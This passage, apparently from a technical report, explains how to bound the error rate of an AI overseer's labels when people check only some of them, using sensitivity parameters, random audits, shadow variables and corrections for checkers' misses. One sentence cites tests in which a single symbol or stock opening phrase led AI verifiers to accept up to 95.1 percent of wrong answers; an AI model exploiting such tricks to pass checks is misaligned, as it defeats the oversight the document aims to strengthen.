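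| What triggers a check | Wrong labels checked | Right labels checked | Γ if 5% are wrong | Γ if 10% are wrong | Γ if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The made-up example | 60% | 10% | 10.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Rejection by GPT-5.5, MMMU-Pro | 59.8% | 15.6% | 6.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Rejection by a language model, MATH-500 | 66.4% | 16.2% | 8.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Rejection by AceMath-7B-RM | 98.0% | 39.2% | 67 | 60 | 37 |

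Γ falls from left to right because errors affect the overall check rate more when they are more common. The values in the last row are probably too high for ordinary errors, since the researchers created that test's wrong answers by artificially corrupting answers.

A verifier's accuracy isn't enough for this calculation. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a verifier that accepts everything is 90 percent accurate, as Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, but its verdicts contain no information about which labels are wrong. Verifiers can also reject too often. In *VerifierBench* (2026), programs that 19 models wrote to check the work of AI agents rejected 79.2 to 96.3 percent of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 percent of valid ones. At a 10 percent error rate, combinations within those ranges imply anything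 from almost no selection to a Γ of 45.

The same verdicts can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose people check only the labels that GPT-5.5 accepts, perhaps because they don't want to spend time on answers that look bad. With GPT-5.5's MMMU-Pro rates and 10 percent of labels wrong, Γ is still 5.9, because the sensitivity model is symmetric between checking and not checking. But now 5 percent of the checked labels are wrong, compared with 30 percent of the unchecked ones.

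Most pipelines check labels for several reasons, which weakens the selection. Suppose people check half of the labels that GPT-5.5 rejects and one in eight of those it accepts, which is again about 20 percent overall. Knowing the verdict changes the odds of a check by up to a factor of 4, but knowing the truth changes them by a factor of only 2.1.

Disagreement between two models is an even weaker trigger for checking. *HALLMARK* compares two citation checkers on 1,119 entries. Both were right on 620, both were wrong on 274, and they disagreed on 225. If people checked only the disagreements, and each model was right on half of them, Γ would be about 1.6 for either model's labels. The checks would miss all 274 errors that the models share.

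A value calculated for one pair of models may not suit another. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family of models, and slightly fewer from other families.

Training can also make errors harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues asked language models to judge solutions to school mathematics problems written by Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model. Tulu's training included direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better-rated of two responses. The judges first saw only the answer, then read the written solution. Of the wrong answers they missed at first, they caught 71.7 percent on reading solutions from before this training stage and 60.2 percent on reading solutions from after it. If they rejected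 right answers as often as before, the odds ratio of rejection for wrong versus right answers fell by about 40 percent.

In extreme cases, the direction of the bias can reverse. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase led verifiers to accept up to 95.1 percent of wrong answers. A verifier that accepted that many wrong answers and still rejected 16.2 percent of right ones would send right labels for checking at more than three times the rate of wrong ones. A developer who assumed that suspicion always over-represents errors would then badly misjudge how common errors are among the unchecked labels.

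### Breaking points and Γ-values

A breaking point is the smallest Γ at which a stated conclusion no longer holds. In the running case, the claim that at most 10 percent of all labels are wrong has a breaking point of 2.25. Readers still have to judge whether selection could be that strong, but reporting the breaking point lets them do so from their own view of the pipeline, without rerunning the analysis.

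Jin and colleagues compute such a number for each individual and call it the Γ-value. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an answer that the overseer graded 80 deserves at least 60. The developer computes a 90 percent interval with only a lower limit and raises Γ until that limit falls to 60. That Γ is the answer's Γ-value. If the limit is already below 60 at Γ = 1, the Γ-value is 1.

In the running case, with normally distributed errors, a uniform check rate and many checks, an unchecked grade has a Γ-value of 1.2 if it is 15 points above the required level, 2.2 at 20 points above, and 4.2 at 25 points above.

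Jin and colleagues interpret this as a series of hypothesis tests, one for each Γ. In the grading example, each null hypothesis is that the true grade is below 60 and hidden selection is no stronger than Γ. The developer rejects it if the interval at that Γ lies entirely at or above 60. Rejecting the hypothesis means concluding that the grade is at least 60 or selection is stronger than Γ.

Testing every possible Γ does not require the usual correction for multiple testing here. Call the real strength of selection Γ*. If the true grade is below 60, the hypotheses for Γ* and all larger values are true. Because the intervals only get longer as Γ grows, rejecting any of these hypotheses means also rejecting the one for Γ*. That happens at most 10 percent of the time, because the interval at Γ* has 90 percent coverage. The chance that a grade is below 60 and still gets a Γ-value above Γ* is therefore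 at most 10 percent.

That 10 percent is an average over all items, so the share of mistakes among items with high Γ-values can be higher. Jin and colleagues found no mistakes among these items in simulations where the treatment had varying effects. They attribute this to the procedure being conservative, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

Γ-values from the marginal procedure and the PAC procedure are not comparable, so a report has to name the procedure it used. At a uniform check rate with many checks and a 90 percent target, the two cut-off rules given earlier imply that an item with a Γ-value of g under the marginal procedure has one of about 0.1 + 0.9g² under the PAC procedure, before any allowance for sampling error. For example, the grade that is 25 points above the required level has a Γ-value of 4.2 under the marginal procedure and 16 under the PAC procedure.

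### Γ-values in the student mindset study

Jin and colleagues tested for a positive effect on each of about 2,250 students who took part in the mindset programme, and computed a Γ-value for each student. In one run with the marginal procedure, 20 percent of the participants had a Γ-value above 1.05 and 7.2 percent had one above 2, with some values near 5. Averaged over ten runs, the share above 2 was the 6.8 percent given earlier, and about 2 percent were above 5. Under the PAC procedure, about 2.5 percent were above 10 and a few reached 25, roughly as expected from the conversion above. Evidence of harm was much rarer, with the marginal procedure finding a negative effect for 0.4 percent of participants at Γ = 2.

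The paper describes the high values as strong evidence that the programme helped some students. That may be reasonable for a single student, but the counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method makes some mistakes by design and those mistakes also produce high Γ-values. If the participation rate were the same for everyone, a one-sided interval at Γ = 2 would leave out 2.7 percent of the non-participants. Selection alone could make results that good twice as common among participants, so up to 5.4 percent of them could have a Γ-value above 2 even if the programme helped nobody. The observed 6.8 percent is only a little higher. With selection of strength 5, up to 13.5 percent could be above 2 and 2.2 percent above 5, enough to account for both observed shares.

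### A report for the running case

Suppose the developer chooses Γ = 2 before looking at the results. For the version of the running case with a uniform 20 percent check rate, the report's main table could look like this.

| Conclusion | Worst case at Γ = 2 | Breaking point | Breaking point with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of all 10,000 labels are wrong | 9% | 2.25 | 1.9 |
| At most 10% of the 8,000 unchecked labels are wrong | 10% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
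| At most 5% of unchecked labels with confidence 95 or more are wrong | 1.8% | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| The 90% interval for an unchecked grade is no wider than ±25 points | ±22.1 points | 3.0 | already included |

The first conclusion holds at Γ = 2 only if the developer ignores sampling error, so the report shouldn't claim it. The third conclusion is much safer, and it supports training on the 5,200 most confident unchecked labels even if the developer can't vouch for the rest.

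The text around the table should explain how people chose the 2,000 items, which features the log contains and why the developer settled on Γ = 2. It should also say that Γ is the marginal ratio.

The first three conclusions are at risk only if wrong labels are less likely to be checked than right ones. If checks came entirely from GPT-5.5's rejections, they would over-represent errors, so the first two conclusions would hold even if Γ were 5.9. The third would also hold if the checks over-represented errors among the most confident labels.

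A low breaking point may also reflect a loose method. Take the claim that a 90 percent interval for an unchecked grade needs to extend no more than 20 points either way. With normally distributed errors, this claim breaks at Γ = 1.5 under the marginal procedure, but at Γ = 2.2 under the PAC procedure before sampling error is included.

### The cost of not knowing the strength of selection

The developer would not have to choose Γ if the interval could adapt to the data, staying short if the checks were random and widening if they weren't. Ma and colleagues prove a discouraging lower bound on the length of such an interval when the goal is to estimate a mean.

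For right-or-wrong labels, the mean is the error rate. If the developer knows that the 2,000 checks are a random sample, an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.1 to 6.0 percent. Without that knowledge, a valid interval has to be about as wide as the share of missing truths, 80 percentage points, even if the checks were in fact random. That interval is essentially the earlier range of 1 to 81 percent, which assumes nothing about selection. A justified limit of Γ = 2 gives a range of 3 to 9 percent, before sampling error.

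Stronger assumptions about the values can shorten the interval. The next table shows how the length of the best interval depends on the number of items, n, when the values follow a normal distribution. The "shares" are the proportion of values missing at random and the proportion whose missingness may depend on the value itself.

| What the analyst knows | Values are in fact missing at random | Missingness in fact depends on the value |
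|---|---|---|
| The spread and the shares | 1/√n | 1/√(log n) |
| The shares only | 1/√n | 1/√(log n) |
| The spread only | 1/√(log n) | 1/√(log n) |
| Only an upper limit on the spread | does not shrink | does not shrink |

Not knowing the shares therefore matters most when missingness doesn't depend on the value. If missingness does depend on the value, an analyst who knows the spread loses little by not knowing the shares, because the interval shrinks very slowly anyway. The analyst does worse without assuming a normal distribution. If 80 percent of the values are missing and the analyst knows only that the standard deviation is at most 10 points, the interval for the mean can't be reliably shorter than 20 points, however large the log.

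Ma and colleagues give an example with 1,136 Aymara students in Chile, 847 of whom took a university entrance test in mathematics. Scores range from 150 to 850. If they assume only those limits, the 95 percent interval for the average score of all 1,136 students is 338 to 645. Assuming that the scores are distributed symmetrically narrows it to 447 to 567.

A second example uses data on smoking and birthweight from 4,642 mothers. Babies whose mothers didn't smoke weighed an estimated 284 grams more. But the interval that adapts to unknown selection runs from −641 to 1,209 grams, even though the analysis assumes normally distributed weights with a known spread.

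These results also apply to the marginal sensitivity model. Take the earlier three-way split of the items, with a share a that people always check, a share b that they never check and a share s for which checking may depend on the truth. Ma and colleagues prove that any such process satisfies the marginal model with

Γ = (1 + s/a)(1 + s/b).

For the shares that matched Γ = 3 at a 20 percent check rate (7.7, 57.1 and 35.2 percent), the formula gives 9. This is higher because the formula must hold for any overall check rate that these shares allow, whereas 3 applies to the actual rate recorded in the log, 20 percent. An analyst who lets the data determine Γ must allow for all such processes, so the minimum lengths above still apply. Jin and colleagues suggest that a small amount of randomised data might help calibrate Γ, which for an overseer would mean a random audit.

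## Designing checks so that less must be assumed

A small random audit can be used to calibrate Γ, but it also makes Γ unnecessary for the labels it covers, because random selection doesn't depend on whether a label is right. Other changes to the checking process remove only part of the assumption, but some need few or no extra checks. The designs below are ordered by how much they leave to assume, starting with the least.

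### A random audit of the unchecked labels

Suppose the developer picks 300 of the 8,000 unchecked labels at random and people check all 300. If a share p of the 8,000 labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5 percent when p is 0.99 percent, so an audit that finds no errors gives a 95 percent upper limit on p of about 1 percent. The limit is roughly 3/n when an audit of n labels finds no errors, so 60 labels give a limit of about 5 percent and 3,000 give 0.1 percent.

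An audit of this overseer will probably find some errors. If 15 of the 300 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 percent and the upper limit is 7.6 percent. The 2,000 existing checks also found an error rate of 5 percent, but their upper limit for the unchecked labels is 5.9 percent times Γ. The 300 random checks therefore give a tighter limit if Γ could be above about 1.3.

The audit should sample from the labels that the developer wants to use. If only the 5,200 unchecked labels with a confidence of 95 or more will go into training, the lottery can be limited to those. Three errors in 300 would then give an upper limit of 2.6 percent, compared with 4.5 percent from the existing checks at Γ = 3.

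An audit also makes it possible to use ordinary split conformal prediction for grades again. With 300 audited grades and a 90 percent target, the cut-off is the 271st smallest score. If the audited errors have the same normal distribution as before, the half-width is about 16.4 points, compared with 25.1 for the marginal procedure at Γ = 3.

Medical statisticians call this design double sampling. *Double sampling for informatively missing data in electronic health record-based comparative effectiveness research* (2022) describes following up some of the patients whose outcomes are missing, for example by telephoning them or reading their charts. *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) gives an example from weight-loss surgery, where patients who fail to lose weight may have more complete records because they stay in contact with their doctors.

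Follow-up solves the problem only if checkers can decide the labels they follow up on. Suppose they can't decide nine of the 300 labels and find no errors in the rest. Counting those nine as wrong raises the upper limit from 1 to 5.2 percent. Replacing them with nine easier labels would bring hidden selection back.

The chance of an audit can differ between groups of labels, as long as the developer sets it and the log records the groups. Choi and colleagues divide a model's answers by stated confidence, check a random sample from each group and weight each result by the group's size. The estimate is unbiased even if the stated confidence is badly calibrated. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark on which it got 80.5 percent right. With 200 checks, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched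 its size. A simple random sample of the same size would have an error of about 2.8 points. The error rose to 4.56 points when every group got the same number of checks, because many checks then went to groups with few answers.

### Measuring the bias of the other checks

An audit also shows how far off the existing checks were. Suppose 10 percent of all labels are actually wrong, and an audit of 400 unchecked labels finds 45 errors, or 11.25 percent, where the existing checks found 5 percent. The ratio of the two rates, 2.25, estimates λ for wrong labels. Its 95 percent interval, allowing for sampling error in both rates, is about 1.6 to 3.1. The developer can conclude that the existing checks missed errors and use this range to choose Γ for later batches that go through the same checking process.

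However, this ratio is an average, and Γ has to hold for every kind of label. In the earlier example with confident errors, the average ratio was 1.48, but Γ had to be 3. A developer who plans to use a gate should therefore measure the ratio among the labels the gate would admit. This takes more checks because errors are rarer among those labels. In that example, an audit of 400 labels with a confidence of 90 or more would find about 18 errors, and the interval for the ratio would run from about 1.6 to 5.5.

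### A guaranteed minimum check rate

The developer can also add random checks to the pipeline, so that every label has at least a 5 percent chance of being checked, whatever else triggers a check. Checkers will then find at least 5 percent of the wrong labels on average. If they find 100 wrong labels, there are at most about 2,000 in all, or 20 percent of the 10,000 labels. Allowing for sampling error raises this limit to about 2,350.

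With an overall check rate of 20 percent, a 5 percent minimum means that the odds of checking a wrong label can be at most 4.75 times lower than average. The lottery guarantees this limit, so we don't have to assume it. Raising the minimum to 10 percent would reduce the maximum number of wrong labels from 2,000 to 1,000. A minimum of 1 percent would add no information, because we already know from the log that at most 8,100 labels are wrong.

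The lottery has to apply to wrong labels as much as to right ones. Rambachan and colleagues assume a weaker condition, that every combination of recorded features has some minimum chance of selection. Checkers could meet that condition while avoiding the wrong labels among cases with the same features. Drawing the lottery before anyone looks at the answers satisfies both conditions.

It is worth adding a column to the log to record which labels the lottery picked, because those labels are a random audit of the whole set. A 5 percent lottery draws about 500 of the 10,000 labels. If 25 of those 500 are wrong, the upper limit on the overall error rate is 6.9 percent. Without the extra column, the same checks support only the limit of 20 percent.

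### Labels that a fixed rule never checks

Suppose the pipeline checks only the 2,000 labels with the lowest stated confidence. The remaining 8,000 have no chance of being checked, and no finite Γ helps, because no checked labels have the same features. The error rate across all 10,000 labels could be anywhere from 1 to 81 percent.

Checking a random sample of the 8,000 solves this with little extra work. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, at most about 80 of the 8,000 are wrong, so the whole set contains at most about 180 errors, or 1.8 percent. The developer doesn't need Γ for the other 2,000 either, because people checked them all. A process that applies a strict rule and randomly samples the rest is therefore easier to analyse than one in which checkers use their own judgement about what to check.

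Random sampling matters most where a rule assumes that labels are correct. The two citation checkers compared earlier agreed on 894 entries and were both wrong on 274 of them. Checking only their disagreements would miss these errors, but a random sample of 30 of the 894 entries would contain about nine.

### Reviewers who check at different rates

A scheduling system that assigns labels to reviewers at random creates an instrument, even if each reviewer chooses freely what to check. Every reviewer's pile has the same error rate, apart from chance. This rate is at least the share of a pile that its reviewer found wrong, and at most 100 percent minus the share that the reviewer found right. Rambachan and colleagues derive such limits for each decision-maker, then keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

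Suppose reviewers A and B each get 1,000 labels. A checks 300 that look doubtful and finds 80 wrong. B checks all but the hardest 100 and finds 50 wrong.

| | Found wrong | Found right | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 8% | 22% | 8% to 78% |
| Reviewer B | 5% | 85% | 5% to 15% |
| Both | | | 8% to 15% |

A's search for errors sets the lower limit, and B's thoroughness sets the upper one. If the log didn't record who had which label, the range would be 6.5 to 46.5 percent. The combined range is 7 points wide, which is 100 percent minus the identification index that Lee and colleagues define. Here the index is the highest share found wrong plus the highest share found right, 8 + 85 = 93 percent.

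Using several reviewers helps little if each checks only a small share of their labels. If two reviewers each get half of the 10,000 labels, and one checks 10 percent and finds 40 errors while the other checks 30 percent and finds 60, the range for the error rate is 1.2 to 71.2 percent, compared with 1 to 81 percent from the whole log. It would be better to have one reviewer check nearly everything in a small random pile. As Lee and colleagues note, the index doesn't depend on how many items each reviewer gets, although a small pile increases sampling error.

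If the combined lower limit is above the upper one by more than chance could explain, the assignment wasn't random or the reviewers apply different standards. Choosing the tightest limits from noisy data tends to make the range too narrow. Rambachan and colleagues estimate the limits using smooth approximations to the maximum and minimum.

Lee and colleagues use the same idea to compute intervals for grades. For every possible true grade, their method picks the reviewer most likely to have revealed it, then widens the interval until the revealed part of the distribution inside it reaches the target. They tested the method with a 90 percent target on survey data, hiding known outcomes in a way that depended on the outcomes. For British men's wages, with benefit income as the instrument, coverage was 90.3 percent, compared with 84.9 or 86.8 percent for weighted conformal prediction, depending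 on the features used. For Americans' heights, with the interviewer as the instrument, coverage was 87.0 percent, which missed the target but beat the 84.2 and 84.7 percent from weighting. The guarantee is only approximate because the method has to estimate how often each interviewer gets an answer.

### A second opinion on every label

An instrument affects which labels get checked but is unrelated to the truth. A shadow variable predicts the truth but is unrelated to checking once the truth and the recorded features are known. *Discussion of "Causal and counterfactual views of missing data models"* (2025) traces both to causal inference, where analysts use similar variables to deal with unmeasured confounding. For an overseer, the shadow variable could be a second model's verdict on each of the 10,000 labels.

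Suppose the second model flags labels that it thinks are wrong, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Checked and right | 190 | 1,710 |
| Unchecked | 1,430 | 6,570 |

The second model flags 80 percent of wrong labels and 10 percent of right ones. It flags 13.5 percent of the checked labels but 17.9 percent of the unchecked ones, which suggests that the unchecked labels contain more errors. To find out how many, let each checked wrong label represent a unchecked wrong ones, and each checked right label represent b unchecked right ones. The flags must add up, so

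80a + 190b = 1,430

20a + 1,710b = 6,570.

The solution is a = 9 and b = 3.74. The unchecked labels therefore include 900 wrong ones, or 11.25 percent, give or take about 2.4 percentage points of sampling error. Chen and colleagues solve the same kind of equations for ratings with any number of levels. The solution is unique only if the proxy has at least as many distinct values as the truth and separates the true values well enough. A yes-or-no verdict can't determine the distribution of grades from 0 to 100, so for grades the method gives a range.

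The calculation assumes that the second model also flags 80 percent of wrong labels and 10 percent of right ones among the unchecked labels. This fails if checkers and the second model react to the same clue, such as sloppy writing. Chen and colleagues add a sensitivity parameter that limits the factor by which the odds of staying unchecked may differ between flagged labels and the average, among labels with the same truth and features. In this example, a factor of 1.2 widens the estimate from 11.25 percent to a range of 8.2 to 14.1 percent, and a factor of 1.5 gives 4.0 to 17.7 percent. That last range is wider than the 1.7 to 15 percent that Γ = 3 gives without a second model, so a second model may be no better than a bound like Γ when this assumption is in doubt.

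Rambachan and colleagues instead assume that the proxy agrees with the truth equally often among checked and unchecked items. Here it agrees on 89.5 percent of the checked labels. If that also holds for the unchecked ones, their error rate is within 10.5 points of the 17.9 percent flagged, or between 7.4 and 28.4 percent. This assumption involves one rate instead of two, but the range is wide. The assumption also tends to fail when errors are more common among the unchecked labels, because the second model is less accurate on wrong labels than on right ones.

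A second model is nearly useless if it flags wrong labels only slightly more often than right ones. If it flagged 15 percent of wrong labels and 10 percent of right ones, the sampling error in the example would be about 32 points instead of 2.4. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, recommends testing how much the proxy (here, the second model) improves a prediction of the truth among checked items. The chi-squared statistic for that improvement should be at least 10 per degree of freedom.

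Bücker reanalysed a study of 9,780 loan applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of them. The original study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because it had almost no effect on acceptance. But it also had almost no connection with default (a statistic of 0.33). Only the credit bureau score had a statistic above 10, and it strongly affected acceptance. Bücker argues that this was inevitable, because a bank that tries to avoid defaults will use any characteristic that predicts them.

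Checkers who look for errors have an incentive to use any helpful clue they can see, so such a clue is probably unsuitable as a shadow variable. It is safer to run the second model after the checks are finished, on information that didn't influence the checkers. If the model's verdict affected which labels were checked, it belongs among the recorded features, where ordinary weighting can use it.

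Choi and colleagues compared this kind of correction with a random audit. Even when they assumed an ideal mix of right and wrong answers for measuring the judge's error rates, the correction needed fewer human labels than an equally precise random audit for only 6 of 56 model pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro. A developer who has to buy new checks should usually spend the money on an audit. A second model makes more sense when the 2,000 checks already exist, because adding it then takes only computing time.

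### Recording why checkers chose each label

If checkers are more likely to check answers they doubt, they can record that doubt. Suppose they rate every answer as doubtful or not before deciding what to check. They rate 1,000 of the 10,000 answers as doubtful, check 600 of these and find 60 wrong. They also check 1,400 of the other 9,000 and find 40 wrong. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's size gives an overall estimate of 3.6 percent, compared with 5 percent if all the checked answers are pooled. Checkers have to rate the answers they pass over as well as those they check, because otherwise nobody can work out the check rate for each group.

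Any hidden selection that remains within each rating still needs a bound, but there is now a reason to choose a smaller Γ.

Checkers may be willing to rate the answers in one batch but not in every later one. Feldman and Romano (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information*, deal with features that are available for the calibration data but not for new items. Their method, privileged conformal prediction, works as follows for a 90 percent target:

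1. Use the privileged information, here the doubt rating, to estimate each calibration item's chance of a check and weight the checked items accordingly.
2. Treat every item in the calibration batch, checked or not, as if it were new. Compute its weighted conformal cut-off with a stricter target of 90 percent plus β, where β is a small number such as 1 percent.
3. Sort these cut-offs and take one that is at least as large as a share 1 − β of them. Use it for all new items.

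A new item's own cut-off can't be computed without its rating, but it exceeds the chosen cut-off at most a share β of the time, and the stricter target in the second step makes up for this. In a large log, one new item adds little to the total weight, so the individual cut-offs hardly differ and the method widens the interval only slightly. With normal errors, the half-width rises from 16.4 points to about 17.0 at β = 1 percent, and would rise to 19.6 at β = 5 percent.

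The guarantee requires that the privileged information explain all of the selection and that the weights be correct. Feldman and colleagues examine what happens when every weight is off by the same amount. Adding a positive constant to every weight makes the weights more equal, which moves the result towards the uncorrected interval. This does no harm if the uncorrected interval is already long enough. If it is too short, the result is long enough only when the error lies in a narrow range below zero, where it increases the differences between weights without making the average weight negative.

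They also propose uncertain imputation, which needs no weights. It predicts the missing truths from the privileged information and adds random noise, so that the filled-in values vary as much as real ones would. Ordinary conformal prediction can then use the whole batch. In their test on survey data about medical care use, uncertain imputation reached the 90 percent target, while privileged conformal prediction with estimated weights fell short. A third method combines these two with uncorrected conformal prediction and is valid if the assumptions of at least one of the three hold. An overseer's developer could use imputation if, for example, a much stronger model had graded one batch but was too expensive for routine use.

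Some pipelines record more about an item the further it gets, for instance when a triage step decides which answers go on to a reviewer. Paul and colleagues handle such data in stages. At each stage, it is enough for either the model of which items drop out or the model of the outcome to be correct. But they too assume that the information recorded so far explains which items drop out next.

### Modelling the selection instead of bounding it

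A developer who can't change the checks could try to estimate hidden selection with a formula. In *Conformal Prediction Under Nonignorable Missingness*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues model the chance of seeing an outcome as a function of both the features and the outcome itself. In the simplest version, the log odds of a check are a weighted sum of the features plus γ times the outcome. After estimating γ, the developer weights each checked item by one over its estimated chance of being checked, then runs conformal prediction as usual. Coverage falls below the target by at most half the average error in the estimated odds of an item staying unchecked.

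We can't determine γ from the log alone, because many low grades among the checks could mean either that the overseer's answers are poor or that checkers look for poor ones. Yi and colleagues describe two ways to tell these apart. One is to assume a formula for the distribution of the observed outcomes as well as for selection. The other is again to find a shadow variable, a recorded feature that predicts the truth but doesn't affect checking once the truth and the other features are known.

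Their simulations used the second approach. In one of the harder cases, with 4,000 items, 40 percent of outcomes missing and a 90 percent target, the uncorrected intervals covered 78.9 percent, ordinary weighting covered 82.5 percent and the new method covered 88.7 percent. But the simulated data contained a valid shadow variable by design. The intervals could also become very long, and in one case with 1,000 items and 60 percent of outcomes missing, they were more than three times as long as intervals based on the complete data.

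The researchers then applied the method to 532 HIV patients, 40 percent of whom had no final blood count. They could measure coverage only on the 321 patients whose counts they had, and the uncorrected intervals already covered at least 90 percent of those counts. The test doesn't show how well the intervals cover the missing counts.

A weak shadow variable makes the estimate of γ unreliable even when the formula is right. In simulations with 8,000 items, Bücker computed confidence intervals for γ that remain valid however weak the variable is. 89 percent of these intervals had finite limits when the variable's correlation with the unexplained part of the outcome was 0.5, but only 7 percent did when it was 0.05. Standard intervals look precise in both cases, but at the lower correlation they contained the true γ only about 90 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

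### Cost and remaining assumptions

A random audit is the best choice for a developer who can run a few hundred more checks, because 300 random checks replace an argument about Γ with a measurement. Marking lottery picks in the log and recording who reviewed what take almost no effort, so they are worth doing in any case. The other designs are mainly useful for old logs or for pipelines where true labels are very expensive.

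| Design | Cost in the running case | What it removes | What the developer still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of unchecked labels | About 300 checks | Γ for the audited batch | Checkers decide every audited label correctly |
| 5% minimum check rate, with lottery picks marked | Up to 500 checks per batch | Γ for every batch | Same as for an audit |
| 5% minimum check rate, picks not marked | Up to 500 checks per batch | The possibility of more than about 2,000 errors | A smaller Γ, if that limit is too loose |
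| Fixed rule plus a random sample of the rest | About 300 checks | Γ for the whole batch | Checkers follow the rule without exception |
| Random assignment of reviewers | Scheduling, and one reviewer who checks nearly everything | Any view of how reviewers choose | Reviewers apply the same standard |
| Second model's verdict on every label | Computing time | Γ, if the verdict is informative | The verdict is unrelated to checking once truth and features are known |
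| Logged reasons for checking | A short rating of every answer | Selection through the logged reasons | No other hidden selection, or a smaller Γ |
| Model of the selection | No extra checks | The need to choose Γ | The formula is right, and usually that a strong shadow variable exists |

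## Wrong checks, changing data and hard items

A correct Γ limits how far the choice of which labels to check can mislead the developer. It doesn't protect against wrong verdicts from the checkers or changes to the pipeline after the analysis. Even with a correct Γ, results can be good on average but bad on hard items, and 2,000 checks can provide only as much information as a few hundred.

### Checkers who miss errors

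Suppose the checkers in the running case miss 30 percent of the overseer's errors and never mark a correct label as wrong. The 100 errors they found are 70 percent of the real number, so about 143 of the 2,000 checked labels, or 7.1 percent, are wrong. At Γ = 3, up to 21.4 percent of the unchecked labels can be wrong, and the overall limit rises from 13 to 18.6 percent. Missed errors also affect a random audit, where 15 errors found in 300 labels would mean about 21 real ones.

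| Errors that checkers miss | Error rate among checked labels | Highest overall error rate at Γ = 3 | Breaking point for "at most 10% wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 13% | 2.25 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 14.4% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 7.1% | 18.6% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 26% | 1.0 |

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) derived a combined limit of this kind for the early COVID-19 pandemic, when few people got a test and the tests missed some infections. The possible infection rate is highest when sensitivity is at its lowest plausible value and selection is least favourable, so a developer can use the worst value of each. Stoye's selection factor compares infected with uninfected people, which makes it a Rosenbaum ratio. With a factor of 3 and 30 percent of errors missed, the overall limit is 16.4 percent instead of 18.6.

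False alarms work in the other direction. If checkers call a share q of the checked labels wrong, miss a share g of the wrong ones and reject a share f of the right ones, the real error rate is

m = (q − f) / (1 − g − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Choi and colleagues give it for people who check a model's answers. When errors are rare, even a few false alarms matter. At a 5 percent error rate, rejecting 1.6 percent of the right labels cancels the effect of missing 30 percent of the wrong ones. For a safe upper limit on the error rate, a developer can set f to zero and needs to know only g.

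The correction for checkers' errors has to come before the multiplication by Γ. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, compare biases to layers that an analyst has to peel off in the reverse of the order they arose. Here labels were selected for checking before the checkers gave their verdicts, so errors in the verdicts have to be corrected first. If checkers miss no wrong labels but reject 2 percent of right ones, a measured error rate of 5 percent is corrected to 3.1 percent. With Γ = 3, the limit for the unchecked labels is then 9.2 percent. Tripling before correcting would give 13.3 percent.

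### How often checkers are wrong

A miss rate of 30 percent is realistic. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, a human annotator missed 4 of the 14 labels that the researchers knew were wrong (29 percent) and raised no false alarms. But that sample is small enough to be compatible with any miss rate from 8 to 58 percent. Across that range, the overall limit in the running case with Γ = 3 varies from 14 to 31 percent.

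Many model judges also make more mistakes by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 percent of the mistakes by the three best small judges were wrong answers they accepted. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise human rights violations, found more misses than false alarms for three judges, by as much as twenty to one, and the reverse for another. These figures are based on counts of mistakes, which also depend on how many wrong answers each test contained, so a developer can't use them directly as miss rates.

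Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reports that panels of 5 to 17 models were wrong on 19 to 37 percent of items, depending on the benchmark. One reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined three language models' verdicts on the items where a small classifier called Jev made its most confident errors. The language models repeated Jev's error in 96 percent of the verdicts, while independent mistakes would have produced about 50 percent. Some of that agreement may come from human labels that were wrong or followed a different standard. Still, the result suggests that a model is a poor checker for another model's confident errors, which are the ones that pass a gate.

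A checking system can also fail after a judge has noticed the problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. The automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted possible bugs in 125, but the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A developer who saw only the gate's output couldn't have corrected its count of zero by dividing by a detection rate, because the result would still be zero.

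### Measuring the miss rate

The most direct way to measure g is to slip labels already known to be right or wrong into the checkers' queue without marking them. If checkers miss 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95 percent interval for g runs from 21 to 40 percent. At the upper end of that interval, the overall limit at Γ = 3 is 21.7 percent, before allowing for sampling error in the 2,000 checks. Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because the estimate of g will be too low if they are easier to spot.

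Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates, and a rule for how many planted items should be right and how many wrong. With few planted items, the estimated rates can take implausible values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the rates to ranges derived from the human-labelled data, which introduces some bias but reduces random error. Estimating the rates separately by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative. Correcting an inaccurate judge's verdicts may not be worthwhile. In simulations in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a test based on a judge's corrected verdicts beat a test on the human labels alone only when the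 judge made few errors of either kind.

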